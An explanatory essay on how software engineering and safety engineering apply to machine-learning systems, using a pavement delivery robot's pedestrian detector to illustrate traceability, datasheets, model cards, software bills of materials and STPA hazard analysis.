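# Software Engineering and Safety Engineering for Machine Learning Systems

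## Software engineering, safety engineering and learned systems

Software engineering is the systematic development, operation and maintenance of computer software. Safety engineering identifies ways a system could hurt people or damage things, then changes the system to remove or control them. Many products need both, and machine learning has made the two harder to separate. A learned system has at least one component whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Its developers keep records of the data, training and tests, trace results back to what produced them, and publish some of this information. Software engineers have long kept similar records to help them make software that works and that other people can test, change and maintain. Safety engineers also keep records, to show that someone has looked for the hazards and dealt with them.

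### Where the two disciplines came from

Textbooks usually date software engineering to a conference that the NATO Science Committee sponsored at Garmisch, Germany, in October 1968. *The origin of “software engineering”* (Meyer, 2013) cites an earlier use of the name, in a letter of August 1966. In it Anthony Oettinger, then president of the Association for Computing Machinery, urged members to see themselves as engineers, "be it hardware engineering or software engineering". According to the Garmisch conference report, *Software Engineering* (Naur and Randell, 1969), the organisers chose the phrase to provoke, since it implied that software makers needed the kind of theory and working discipline that older branches of engineering already had.

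The complaints at Garmisch were mostly about large systems. One participant remarked that payroll programs and sorting routines gave little trouble, but big projects ran late and then did not work as expected. IBM's operating system OS/360 had taken at least 5,000 person-years. Another participant compared the usual method to that of the Wright brothers, who would build a complete aeroplane, "push it off the cliff, let it crash", and start again. Two participants warned that a malfunction could be "a matter of life and death", but the remedies under discussion were better ways to design, produce and service programs. Documentation was among them from the start. One account of programming electronic telephone exchanges sets out thirteen design steps, five of which call for documentation.

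The IEEE Computer Society's *Guide to the Software Engineering Body of Knowledge*, now in its fourth version, gives a reason for documenting software. An engineer who inherits a program without documents can run it to find out what it does, but it is much harder to find out what it was meant to do. A defect is a difference between the two, and requirements documents record what was intended. The guide also adopts a definition of software that includes associated documentation and data, which makes these records part of the product. It places safety outside software engineering, as one of the "cross-cutting disciplines" whose requirements a software project has to implement.

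Safety engineering took its modern form after the Second World War, in several industries at once. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) traces one branch, called system safety, to American military aviation. The US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966, and 8,547 people died in them. The losses were usually blamed on pilot error, but many flight engineers doubted this and argued that designers had to build safety into an aircraft just as they built in performance. Ballistic missiles had no pilots, so pilot error could not explain their accidents. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos during tests within 18 months of the fleet becoming operational. In one silo, the designers had balanced the elevator for raising a fuelled missile and firing it, but had not considered that a crew might have to lower the missile without firing it. The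 first time a crew tried, the drive held until the last five feet, and then the missile dropped.

Until then, engineers had relied on what Leveson calls "fly-fix-fly", in which they investigated a crash, corrected its cause, and flew again. That approach was unsuitable for nuclear weapons, where even one accident is too many. The Air Force published a system safety specification in 1962, and the Department of Defense issued its standard, MIL-STD-882, in June 1969, five months after the NATO report on software appeared. Under the new discipline of system safety, engineers looked for hazards at the start of a project, before they had settled the design.

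ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the two main international standards bodies for people who draft standards, sets out a strict order for dealing with hazards. Designers should first change the design to eliminate or reduce the hazard, then add guards and protective devices, and only after that rely on information for the user. Safety work also involves record-keeping. Leveson counts documenting and tracking each hazard, to leave an audit trail, among the key activities of system safety, so we can't tell from good records alone which discipline produced them.

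### A delivery robot and its detector

A delivery robot that carries groceries along the pavement at walking pace is an example of a learned system. A camera at the front sends images to a pedestrian detector, which marks where people appear in each image. A second program, the planner, uses those marks to decide whether the robot goes on, slows down or stops. The brakes carry out the decision, and a human operator in a control room can take over by radio link. The detector is the only learned component, but it makes the whole robot a learned system.

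Engineers wrote the planner by hand. It might contain a rule that the robot stops if a person stands within three metres on the path ahead, and a reviewer can compare that rule with the requirement. Nobody can write the detector this way, because nobody knows a rule about pixel brightness that identifies every person, whatever their coat or the light, even when a parked van half hides them.

So the developers train it. They collect images and pay people to label the pedestrians in each. The detector itself is a very large formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A training program puts an image through the formula, compares the output with the label, and computes a loss, a number that is higher the more wrong the output was: a missed person adds to it, and so does a mark in the wrong place. Write f(x; w) for the detector's output on image x with weights w,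 and y for the correct label. Training then looks for weights that make the average loss over the n training images small:

L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

The program calculates, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower L. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers L, and repeats both steps many thousands of times. The result is a trained model, which consists of the formula and a file of weights.

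A low loss on the training images is weak evidence that the detector will work on new ones, since the weights may fit peculiarities of the training images. Developers therefore hold back a separate set of labelled images, the test set, and measure the finished model on it. If the detector finds 970 of the 1,000 people in the test set, its detection rate there is 97 per cent. How well this rate predicts performance on the street depends on how closely the test images resemble conditions there. For example, images taken on dry summer afternoons are a poor guide to how well the detector will find people under umbrellas in November rain.

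*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a National Academies report by an American expert committee, warns that even a model with zero loss on its training data has no guaranteed performance on new images. Statistical bounds on the loss exist, but they rely on assumptions that don't hold in practice. The committee also notes that a 5 per cent error rate is considered excellent on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, while conventional safety standards require some critical subsystems to fail less than once in a billion. The comparison is rough, because ImageNet scores count errors per image and safety standards usually count failures per hour of operation. A detector that misses someone in one frame may also catch them in the next. Even allowing generously for these differences, better training alone seems unlikely to close the gap, and the committee concludes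 that designers must plan for uncertain perception.

The developers can still write a requirement for the detector as a whole, for instance that it find 99 in 100 pedestrians within ten metres in daylight, but they cannot trace that requirement to particular weights as a reviewer traces a rule to a line of code. The National Academies describe machine learning as "not specification driven" for this reason, and find that much established knowledge about safeguarding software does not carry over to it. The committee also judges that no one can inspect the inside of a large model for errors or for gaps in what its training covered. A reviewer therefore has to examine records of which images were used, who labelled them, what settings the training program used and which tests followed. For the detector, these records partly replace the source code and specification that a reviewer would use for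 the planner.

### Hazards, risks and requirements

ISO/IEC's guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. It defines a hazard broadly, as a potential source of harm, which would include the robot's battery and its weight. Leveson and Thomas (2018) prefer a narrower definition in the *STPA Handbook*, which teaches System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method of hazard analysis that looks for unsafe control actions as well as broken parts. They define a hazard as a state of the system that, together with certain conditions around it, can lead to harm, such as "the robot is moving towards a person and is too close to stop in time". Whether the person gets hurt depends partly on things the designers can't control, such as whether she looks up from her phone. The narrower definition is more useful to engineers because it identifies what they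 can change.

Risk combines the severity of a possible harm with its likelihood. In the ISO/IEC guide, likelihood depends on how much people are exposed, how often the dangerous event occurs, and whether the harm can be avoided or limited. The same robot, with the same detector and top speed, poses a greater risk outside a nursing home than on a business park, because the residents step aside less easily and are more likely to be badly hurt if they fall. Safety is freedom from intolerable risk, and what is tolerable depends on the current values of society. The guide defines "safe" as protected from recognised hazards, though the word is commonly misunderstood to mean protected from all hazards. A system can therefore be called safe even if it has hazards that nobody has thought of.

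A component fails when it does not do what its specification requires, and reliability is how consistently a system or component meets its specification. Leveson and Thomas warn analysts not to list failures as hazards. A failed camera may cause a hazard, but it endangers nobody if the robot is parked. A reliable robot may also be unsafe. It can endanger a person while every part is working, for example if the engineers calculated its stopping distance for dry pavement and it has rained.

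A requirement is a condition or capability that the system must have. Many requirements come from customers, who may want their groceries within half an hour, for example. A safety requirement comes from a hazard, and the handbook derives one by restating the hazard as a condition that prevents it. "The robot is too close to a person to stop in time" becomes "the robot must keep at least its stopping distance from every person". If the robot does get too close, a further requirement is that it must detect this and limit the force of any contact. Neither requirement names a solution, such as a camera or a bumper. The handbook advises against doing so this early because the team may then overlook a better solution, which could be as simple as a lower top speed.

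### Records and the people who need them

Documentation is the written record of what the developers built, what they built it from, why they built it that way, and how it performed in tests. Traceability is the ability to follow links between requirements, data, code, trained models, tests and hazards, in both directions. Suppose the robot knocks over a woman on crutches. With good links, an investigator can identify the exact weights the robot was running, find the images used to train them, and count how many showed anyone on crutches. In the other direction, an engineer who hears that a contractor mislabelled a batch of images can find every model trained on that batch and every robot that carries one of those models.

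Safety engineers also record links. The *STPA Handbook* labels each hazard, in brackets, with the losses it can lead to, and each safety constraint with the hazards it guards against. Traceability covers both these links and those from training runs to datasets, so a project may have many links between runs and datasets but none from its requirements to hazards.

Transparency is the degree to which suitable information about a system reaches the people who need it, so even thorough documentation adds little if no outsider reads it. Different people need different information. For example, the city council that licenses the robot needs to know where and when it may run, while the operator in the control room needs to know in what weather the detector does badly. ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) catalogues information elements and their relevance to different stakeholders.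 A familiar format for such information is the model card, a short standard document on a model's intended use, test results and limits.

Interpretability, or understanding a model's inner workings, is often called transparency too. The Alan Turing Institute's *Transparency and Explainability* treats it as part of transparency. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the American standards institute NIST, lists "accountable and transparent" and "explainable and interpretable" as separate characteristics of a trustworthy system. The distinction is worth keeping because a system can have either without the other. The robot's maker could publish every fact about its images and tests even if nobody could explain why the detector missed a man carrying a mattress. Conversely, a researcher at the company might work out the reason without disclosing it.

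### The two questions

It is not obvious which discipline a learned system's records belong to, or how preventing hazards differs from the goals those records serve. These questions would matter less if the same people did both jobs, but the National Academies found minimal interaction between the machine learning and safety engineering communities, and differences in their methods, standards and cultures. The disciplines also overlap in principle. ISO/IEC's guide tells drafters to distinguish the role of quality from that of safety, but adds that quality requirements may be necessary to ensure that a product consistently meets its safety requirements.

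Whether the records belong to software engineering or safety engineering affects who keeps them and what they contain. If they belong to software engineering, the team that trains the detector can keep them as part of its routine work and judge them by ordinary standards, such as whether a colleague could rebuild the model or trace a fault. If they belong to safety engineering, someone has to start from the hazards, which requires knowledge of brakes, kerbs and elderly pedestrians as well as training runs. Rebuilding the detector requires the exact images, code and settings, but not a note that people on crutches are slow to step aside. A safety engineer may need that note to work out the required stopping distance.

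Most of all, the answer affects what a buyer, a regulator or a court may conclude from a complete file. Suppose the robot's maker hands over every image, setting and test result, and every link between them works. The file is good evidence that the developers know what they built and can repair it. Whether the robot is acceptably safe also depends on whether they searched for its hazards and whether their tests are relevant to the ones they found. A file can be a complete record of the detector and not mention any hazards.

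## How a trained model is traced, documented and disclosed

Programmers usually trace software by noting which requirement each function was written to meet. Nobody chose the individual weights in the robot's detector, so its developers instead trace the data, settings and tests behind it. They share some of this information outside the team, in documents whose formats mostly date from 2018 or later.

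### From requirement to code and back

The simplest trace is a label. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a comment above a function in the source code that contains only the number of the requirement the function implements. Suppose requirement 12 for the whole robot is that it must keep at least its stopping distance from every person. The software team derives a narrower requirement, 12.3, that the planner must command a stop when the detector marks a person within three metres on the path ahead. One function in the planner carries the label 12.3, as does a test that places a simulated person 2.9 metres away and checks that the planner commands a stop.

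*SWE-052*, a rule in NASA's software handbook, requires project managers to maintain links from higher-level requirements to software requirements, then to the design, then to the code. Each software requirement also needs links to the tests that verify it and to any defects found against it. Engineers must be able to follow all of these links in both directions. Many teams keep them in a large table, where an empty cell indicates a problem. If a requirement has no test, nobody has checked that the software meets it, and if it has no code, someone probably forgot to write it. NASA calls code without a requirement an "orphan", which may be a harmless leftover or may do something that nobody asked for. The team discusses each orphan and adds the missing requirement if the code is necessary.

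The links also help when something changes. If a new battery makes the robot too heavy to stop within three metres, an engineer can look up 12.3 and find every function and test that relies on the old figure.

Civil aviation applies traceability very strictly. According to *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), DO-178, the main standard for airborne software, requires developers to trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code. This doesn't prove that the code is right, since a function can be labelled with the correct requirement and still contain a mistake. Aravantinos and Diehl regard traces as a pragmatic substitute for a proper argument. Traces at least make somebody think about why a piece of code is there, and they show a reviewer where to look.

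### Where the chain breaks

The detector's traceability chain has a requirement at the top and a file of weights at the bottom, but no low-level requirements in between. Aviation engineers call a requirement "low-level" if a programmer can write code from it without further information. Aravantinos and Diehl argue that a detector generally cannot have such requirements. If engineers could break the detector's task into steps that precise, they would not need to train it.

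Developers could try to add the labels after training, using a program that estimates which training images most influenced a given weight. Aravantinos and Diehl consider such links irrelevant in practice because nobody can interpret what one small unit of the network is for. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) likewise treats matching weights to functions as practically impossible.

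Interpretability research might one day help restore tracing. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes a technique that showed that a network trained to steer a car responded to lane markings, road edges and parked vehicles, as its designers would have hoped. But the paper found no proof that such methods were complete enough to restore tracing. Designers mostly used them to improve their networks and rarely to support a safety assessment.

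The break also disables a standard check on testing. For conventional software, engineers run all the tests derived from requirements and see which code never ran. That code may be an orphan, or there may be too few tests. A neural network performs the same simple arithmetic on every image, and its behaviour depends on the numbers it multiplies by. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input achieved 100 per cent code coverage. In the robot's case, a single photograph of an empty pavement might run every line of the detector's code without testing whether it can find a person. Engineers therefore lose their usual way of finding behaviour that nobody asked for, and *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) concludes that tracing can no longer show that an implementation is complete.

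Dmitriev and colleagues offer a way to comply with DO-178C, the current version of the standard. Developers would train the network before the software process begins, then treat the trained network as the low-level requirements. The standard grades software from Level A, whose failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, whose failure has no effect on safety. At Level D, the objectives for low-level requirements don't apply, so developers don't have to trace them. This is a sensible reading of the rules, but it works because Level D has fewer objectives. It doesn't supply the missing trace link, which matters again for any component whose failure could seriously hurt someone.

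### What developers trace instead

Aravantinos and Diehl look for substitutes by asking what information is enough to produce the program. Low-level requirements and a design are enough for the planner, while the detector needs whatever the engineers feed into the training program.

| Software that people write | Trained network |
|---|---|
| High-level requirements | High-level requirements, unchanged |
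| Low-level requirements and software architecture | Training data, network architecture and learning configuration |
| Source code | The network's code and its weights |
| High-level tests | Labelled test images, on which nobody expects a perfect score |
| Low-level tests | No equivalent |

The National Academies committee describes the training examples as the learned component's specification, and an incomplete one, because nobody can collect every possible image. It recommends that designers set requirements for the training data, stating how much they need and along which dimensions it must vary. They would begin by listing scenarios, such as crossing a side road in rain. For each scenario, they would collect some images, train a trial model, and plot its accuracy against the number of images. They would then extend that curve to estimate how many images they need to reach their target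 accuracy.

It is hard to link images usefully to a broad requirement. If the requirement is to recognise obstacles in towns, every image from a town links to it, so the link doesn't justify including any particular image. Aravantinos and Diehl propose an intermediate document, the domain coverage model, which divides "towns" into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts. The robot's version might list bus stops, kerb ramps and underpasses, each in several kinds of weather. An engineer links each image to a part and each part to the requirement. A part with no images is a visible gap, like a requirement with no code. If thousands of images share one part, it is probably too broad to be useful. Aravantinos and Diehl don't say how many is too many, and they accept that a team may have to revise the list after seeing the data. The method cannot reveal a gap for a situation missing from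 the list.

Developers also need the provenance of the data, a record of where each item came from and what people did to it afterwards. For one of the robot's images, this includes the camera and its calibration, the time and place, any cropping, and the person who labelled it. Datasets also change, for example when a contractor corrects some labels or a resident asks the company to delete a picture of her front door. Each version therefore needs its own identifier, and each trained model needs a link to the version it was trained on. Aravantinos and Diehl remark that teams easily lose track of this. The chain from sources through dataset versions to models is called lineage.

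Labelling rules deserve their own record because they determine what the detector counts as a person. A labeller has to decide whether to mark someone behind a glass door, or a pair of legs visible beneath a van. The National Academies warn that missing or badly placed boxes can damage a detector's performance. Suppose the robot's detector ignores half-hidden people. If the rules required labellers to mark them, the labellers made mistakes and someone can correct the labels. If the rules were to skip them, the detector learned to ignore them from labels that followed the rules, so correcting labels against the same rules will not help.

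The learning configuration is everything that affects training apart from the data and the architecture: the loss function, the number of steps, the software and hardware versions, and the random seeds. A seed is the number a computer uses to generate a sequence of apparently random choices. These usually include the starting weights and the order of the images, so two runs on the same data with different seeds produce different detectors. Aravantinos and Diehl want the configuration recorded in enough detail to identify, together with the data and the architecture, exactly one trained network.

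Aravantinos and Diehl also want engineers to keep a record of their failed attempts. Developers arrive at a network largely by trial and error, and often the only reason for a setting is that it scored better than the one before. They therefore propose linking each version to its predecessor and to both scores. They admit that a dishonest developer could get around this by presenting the final attempt as a lucky first one.

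The safety conference SAFECOMP rejected their paper in 2019, and they included the anonymous reviews as an appendix. One reviewer liked the record of attempts but objected that links from requirements to training data give no confidence that the trained network will meet those requirements. The objection seems right, because a reviewer who follows a label in the planner reaches code and can read what it does, while a link in the detector leads to images, which show only what the detector had a chance to learn.

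Evidence of what the detector learned has to come from tests, and a single overall score can hide poor results in particular conditions. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 people in the robot's test set appear in poor light, in pictures taken in underpasses, and that the detector found 11 of them. Its overall detection rate is still 97 per cent, but its rate in poor light is 55 per cent. With only 20 people, the true rate in poor light could plausibly be anywhere from about 34 to 74 per cent, so the team would need more dark images to know how bad the problem is.

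Finally, engineers need a log to trace what happened on the street. It should record which model the robot was running, the camera images, the detector's output, the planner's commands and when the operator took over. Storing every image would be expensive and would raise privacy concerns among neighbours, so a company might keep only the seconds around a collision or an emergency stop. It would then have no record of cases where the detector missed a pedestrian who stepped aside in time.

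### Datasheets, cards and bills of materials

Most people outside the company will not read these records directly, but they may get a summary in a standard format. Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document*, guidance from a non-profit group of companies, universities and charities, describes documentation as both a document and the process of writing it. It warns that some information is lost for good if a team leaves the writing until after development.

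Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took their idea from electronics, where even a simple capacitor comes with a sheet giving its test results and recommended uses. Datasets had nothing similar, and developers were training models on data whose limits they didn't know. Gebru and colleagues mention three commercial programs that classified the gender of lighter-skinned men almost perfectly, while their error rates for darker-skinned women were as high as 33 per cent. A datasheet consists of answers to questions in seven groups:

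- motivation
- composition
- collection process
- preprocessing, cleaning and labelling
- uses
- distribution
- maintenance

A datasheet is mainly for people deciding whether to use a dataset, but it is also meant to influence the people who create the dataset. They should read all the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. For this reason, Gebru and colleagues oppose automating the answers. They tried early versions on product teams at two large technology companies and found that the teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so they spread them among the other sections. One question now asks whether anything about the data could lead to unfair treatment or other harm in future uses.

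Datasheets are not intended to track provenance or versions, or to prove what a dataset contains, so a company that wants to investigate its robot's mistakes also needs lineage records. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) would add a few questions about security to datasheets. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) would bar any training dataset without a datasheet from an organisation's registry, the catalogue from which its teams pick their data.

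Model cards do a similar job for the trained model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, were responding to cases in which people discovered a model's systematic errors only after its release. One of them was Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, whose face commercial recognition systems failed to detect. A model card is one or two pages long and has nine sections:

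- model details, including the version
- intended use
- factors that may affect performance
- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for many readers, including software developers, buyers, policymakers and people the model affects. They ask for results broken down by groups of people, by instrument, such as the type of camera, and by environment, because face detectors, for example, often do worse in low light. In the section on factors, developers state which factors are likely to matter, which ones they tested, and why the two lists differ. An honest card for the robot's detector could have listed dusk as relevant but untested.

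The card also has a prompt for who might be harmed, how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. This prompt is the closest to safety engineering, because risk combines likelihood and severity. But the card provides no method for finding harms, and developers who can't determine them are allowed to write that they considered the matter and don't know. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a card's accuracy depends on its creators' honesty. Many published cards fall well short of the proposal. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) treated this as a software documentation problem and built a tool that prompts developers to write the card while they are still working on the model.

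The original template suits a small, single-task model better than a general-purpose model. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the template has no dedicated place for safety evaluations or risk assessments. A separate proposal, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), combines a reporting template with data from individual test runs and benchmark information, and adapts the display to different kinds of reader.

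Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now publish system cards, which cover a model together with the safeguards around it. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products that use the same underlying model. Fable has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so a buyer could not learn the difference between the two products from a description of the weights alone.

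System cards have no agreed list of fields. Anthropic's mostly report tests that the company ran before release, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes assessments of alignment risk alongside results on coding and scientific reasoning. Outside reviewers also read these cards, which can be long. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, a review on the forum LessWrong. Two days after publishing that card, Anthropic added a dated list of corrections, which lets readers who quoted the first version see what has changed. One correction replaced the name "Mythos" with "Fable" on several figures. The harms discussed in these cards are those of a general-purpose model, so a company that used one of these models to plan its delivery routes would still have to work out for itself how a bad route could injure someone.

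A software bill of materials is an inventory of the components in a program. When researchers find a security flaw in a widely shared component, companies can use the inventory to check quickly whether they use it. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the American cybersecurity agency issued with partner agencies in July, sets out the basic fields for all software. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *Software Bill of Materials for AI* (2026), published in May, provides a further, voluntary list for AI. Its seven groups of fields cover the bill itself, the whole system, the models, the datasets, the infrastructure, security and performance.

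The fields for a model include its name, version, producer, licence, training properties and known limitations, along with any earlier model it came from. They also include a hash, a short string computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. Because the bills are machine-readable, a security team can search thousands of them at once. If someone discovered a backdoor in a popular image model on the internet, the robot's maker could search its bills and find out within minutes whether its engineers had built the detector from that model.

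### A missed pedestrian at dusk

At half past four on a November afternoon, about twenty minutes after sunset, one of the robots runs into a man in a dark coat and bruises his shin. The company wants to know why the robot didn't stop.

The investigator starts with the log. The camera was working, and the man is faintly visible in the images from the last two seconds. The detector marked nobody, so the planner kept the robot moving, as its requirements specified. This points to the detector, and the log gives the hash of the weights file that the robot was running. A name such as "detector 4" might not have identified the file, since engineers sometimes issue two builds under one name.

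The company's model register lists that hash and the training run that produced the model. The run's record gives the settings, the seed and the dataset version. That dataset, version 12, contains 40,000 images, each with a time and a place. The investigator sorts them by brightness and finds 600 dark ones, but all of them were taken in two underpasses and none after sunset.

The contractor who took the pictures may have skipped the evenings, so the investigator checks the data requirement. It specifies images from every district, in dry and wet weather, between 8 am and 6 pm, when the company delivers. The contractor met this requirement, but took the pictures in May and June, when it is still broad daylight at 6 pm. The requirement was incomplete because its author specified the time of day and forgot that the light at a given hour changes with the season.

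Testing missed the gap because the developers had chosen the test images from the same collection. The National Academies recommend that a separate team write its own data requirements for testing. Such a team might have avoided the assumption about daylight, though it could also have made the same one.

The investigation took an afternoon because other people had recorded the links months before. If the log had not included the hash, the investigator could not have been sure which detector to examine. If the training run had not recorded its dataset version, the investigator would have had several candidate versions. Without capture times, someone would have had to guess from each picture whether it showed dusk or an overcast noon. Without a written data requirement, the investigator could have found that the images were missing but not whether the contractor or the company was responsible.

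The team can now fix the detector by adding a data requirement for images taken between sunset and full darkness, collecting a few thousand, retraining, and reporting results in poor light separately. This is good engineering, and the next robot will probably detect a man in a dark coat. But none of the records the investigator opened mentions a hazard. The data requirement was based on the delivery hours, which were based on when people want their groceries.

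A hazard appears in the chain only if someone asks how the robot could hurt people and writes down the answer. A safety engineer might start from the hazard that the robot is too close to a person to stop in time, and list poor light as a possible cause. The engineer could then derive a requirement that the robot detect people at its stopping distance in any light in which it operates, and link the data requirement to it. A reviewer could then have followed the links from the hazard to the images before the first delivery and found none taken at dusk.

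NASA's rule treats the link between a software requirement and a system hazard as separate from the link between that requirement and its higher-level requirement. Early revisions covered only the link to the higher-level requirement, and NASA added system hazards in revision C. According to NASA, the link to hazards lets engineers see which software components the hazard analysis has found critical to safety. Requirements can be linked only to hazards that the analysis has identified. If nobody had thought about poor light, a program that checks for missing links would have reported no missing links.

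## How preventing hazards differs from improving quality

Retraining the detector after the collision at dusk would still leave the robot dependent on one learned component to notice people, so another gap in the training pictures could cause another collision. A safety engineer would also ask how the robot could avoid hurting someone the detector missed. A lower speed after sunset might prevent injury without improving the detector, as might a soft bumper that cuts the power on contact.

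### Reliability and safety

Leveson (2011) argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that accidents also happen when every part does exactly what its specification requires. She calls the contrary assumption, that nobody gets hurt if nothing fails, one of the most pervasive in engineering.

One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed in 1999. Its landing legs unfolded during the descent, and the movement produced false signals in the touchdown sensors. This noise was normal, but the software's requirements did not mention it. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air, 40 metres up according to the *STPA Handbook*. The legs and the software both met their specifications, so making either more reliable would not have prevented the crash.

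A safe system can also contain unreliable parts. Suppose a spring holds the robot's brakes on and an electric current releases them. If the battery has a loose connection, the robot will stop suddenly several times a week. The milk it is delivering will get warm, but nobody will get hurt as long as the robot isn't crossing a road when it stops.

Reliability and safety can conflict, as Leveson shows with a pressure tank. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure inside is higher and the explosion does more damage. *Safety*, a chapter in a textbook on building products with machine learning, retells this example and adds a relief valve, which lets gas out before the pressure becomes dangerous. A tank with a valve can have thinner, less reliable walls and still be safer than a thick-walled tank without one. This applies only if something can raise the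 pressure to bursting point. If the pump is too weak for that, thicker walls do no harm and the valve adds little.

A reliable system can still be unsafe. Leveson's example is a chemical plant that reliably makes its product while leaking toxic material into the neighbourhood. The plant's mission is to make chemicals, and keeping toxins away from the neighbours is a constraint on how it may do so. Some constraints conflict directly with the mission. For example, the most effective protections against the accidental detonation of a nuclear bomb also make it less likely to detonate when someone intends it to.

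Safety also depends on the surroundings. In the 2003 white paper, Leveson points out that a bird strike is much more likely to bring down a given aircraft at Midway Island than at most other places. For these reasons, Leveson treats safety as a property of the whole system. An engineer can measure the detector's miss rate in a laboratory but cannot determine there whether the robot is safe, because its safety also depends on the brakes, the slope of the street and who lives on it.

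### System requirements and safety requirements

The difference is visible in how engineers write requirements. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) compares two requirements for a self-driving car. The system requirement is that the car must get into the correct lane for an approaching turn. The safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would make any other road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, slow down or corner at more than two metres per second squared. That limit is fairly gentle, since a driver braking at that rate from 50 kilometres an hour would take about seven seconds to stop.

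A car can meet either requirement while violating the other. It may reach the correct lane in time by swerving in front of a cyclist, or avoid disturbing anyone by staying in its lane and missing its turn. A tester who counts only completed turns will prefer the car that swerves.

Khlaaf criticises AI developers for often treating a system as safe when it does what they intended, and objects in particular to equating safety with "value alignment", the aim of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match human values. Human values differ and people's intentions are a kind of stakeholder need, so Khlaaf classes alignment as a system requirement. Safety engineering also has to consider harm that comes from the intention itself. One could object that most people's values include not hurting cyclists, so a properly aligned car would not hurt them by swerving. Khlaaf answers that even well-meant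 specifications have unforeseen harmful effects, so someone still has to search for hazards. This is a convincing argument for the search, but it does not show that alignment is irrelevant to safety, since a developer who has found a hazard still needs the system to meet the resulting requirement.

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, makes a similar criticism of the *International AI Safety Report*, arguing that the 96 experts who wrote it mistake the reliability of models for safety. For example, the experts judged that no current method could reliably prevent even "overtly unsafe" outputs. Developers can measure how often a model produces such outputs without knowing where anyone will use it, but safety depends on what happens after the model produces them.

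Dobbe uses two examples to argue that a system's accuracy doesn't determine its safety. Facial recognition has become more accurate, and malicious users can reliably use it against particular groups of people. Weather models sometimes give airlines wrong forecasts, but pilots receive live measurements and train for sudden changes, so these errors usually cost money rather than cause accidents. The weather example is better because it identifies what stops an error from becoming an accident. The facial recognition example involves deliberate misuse, which many engineers would leave to security specialists or the law. Dobbe also acknowledges that the experts call for system safety approaches elsewhere in their report, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis.

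### STPA on the delivery robot

A team that wants to start from hazards can find them with the four-step method in the *STPA Handbook*. The robot is simple enough that we can apply all four steps to it.

The team first decides which losses it wants to prevent, after asking the people with a stake in the robot what they value. Here it settles on L-1, injury to a person, and L-2, damage to property. It then lists the states of the robot that could lead to those losses:

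- H-1: The robot is too close to a person to stop in time [L-1]
- H-2: The robot is standing in the path of vehicles [L-1, L-2]

The handbook recommends no more than about seven to ten hazards at this stage. It also advises against using the word "unsafe" to describe them, since the list is meant to define what unsafe means.

Next, the team draws a diagram of what controls what, with the operator at the top, the planner below, and the brakes and motor at the bottom. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up. Each controller has a process model, its current picture of what it controls. For the planner, this is a list of the people the detector has marked and their distances. For the operator, it is whatever she has gathered from the video. The diagram alone can expose a flaw. The operator is supposed to step in when the detector misses someone, but her video comes from the same camera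 the detector uses, so in poor light she may miss the same person.

In the third step, the team asks how each command could lead to a hazard. The handbook gives four ways, shown here for the planner's command to stop.

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The planner does not command a stop when a person is within stopping distance on the path ahead [H-1] |
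| The controller gives it | The planner commands a stop while the robot is on a road crossing [H-2] |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The planner commands a stop only after the robot is too close to a person to stop in time [H-1] |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The planner releases the brakes before the person has left the path [H-1] |

Every entry needs a context, because a command to stop is neither safe nor unsafe in itself. The context must describe the real state of the street, such as "when a person is on the path". "When the planner's list is empty" is a possible cause of the problem, so it belongs in the fourth step. The handbook says that these four types are provably complete, which assures the team that it has considered every way a command can go wrong. The team still has to think of the contexts.

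Each unsafe command becomes a safety requirement, which the handbook calls a constraint. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020), a set of teaching slides, gives simple patterns in which a controller "shall" provide a command in one context and "shall not" provide it in another. Written this way, the planner's constraints are that it shall command a stop when a person is within stopping distance ahead and shall not command one while the robot is on a crossing.

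Those two requirements conflict if the robot is halfway across the road and a child steps in front of it. Leveson describes a similar conflict with train doors, which must stay shut unless the train is at a platform but must open anywhere in an emergency. The robot's designers could give the child priority and also keep the robot off the crossing until its path to the far side is clear, so that the conflict arises less often.

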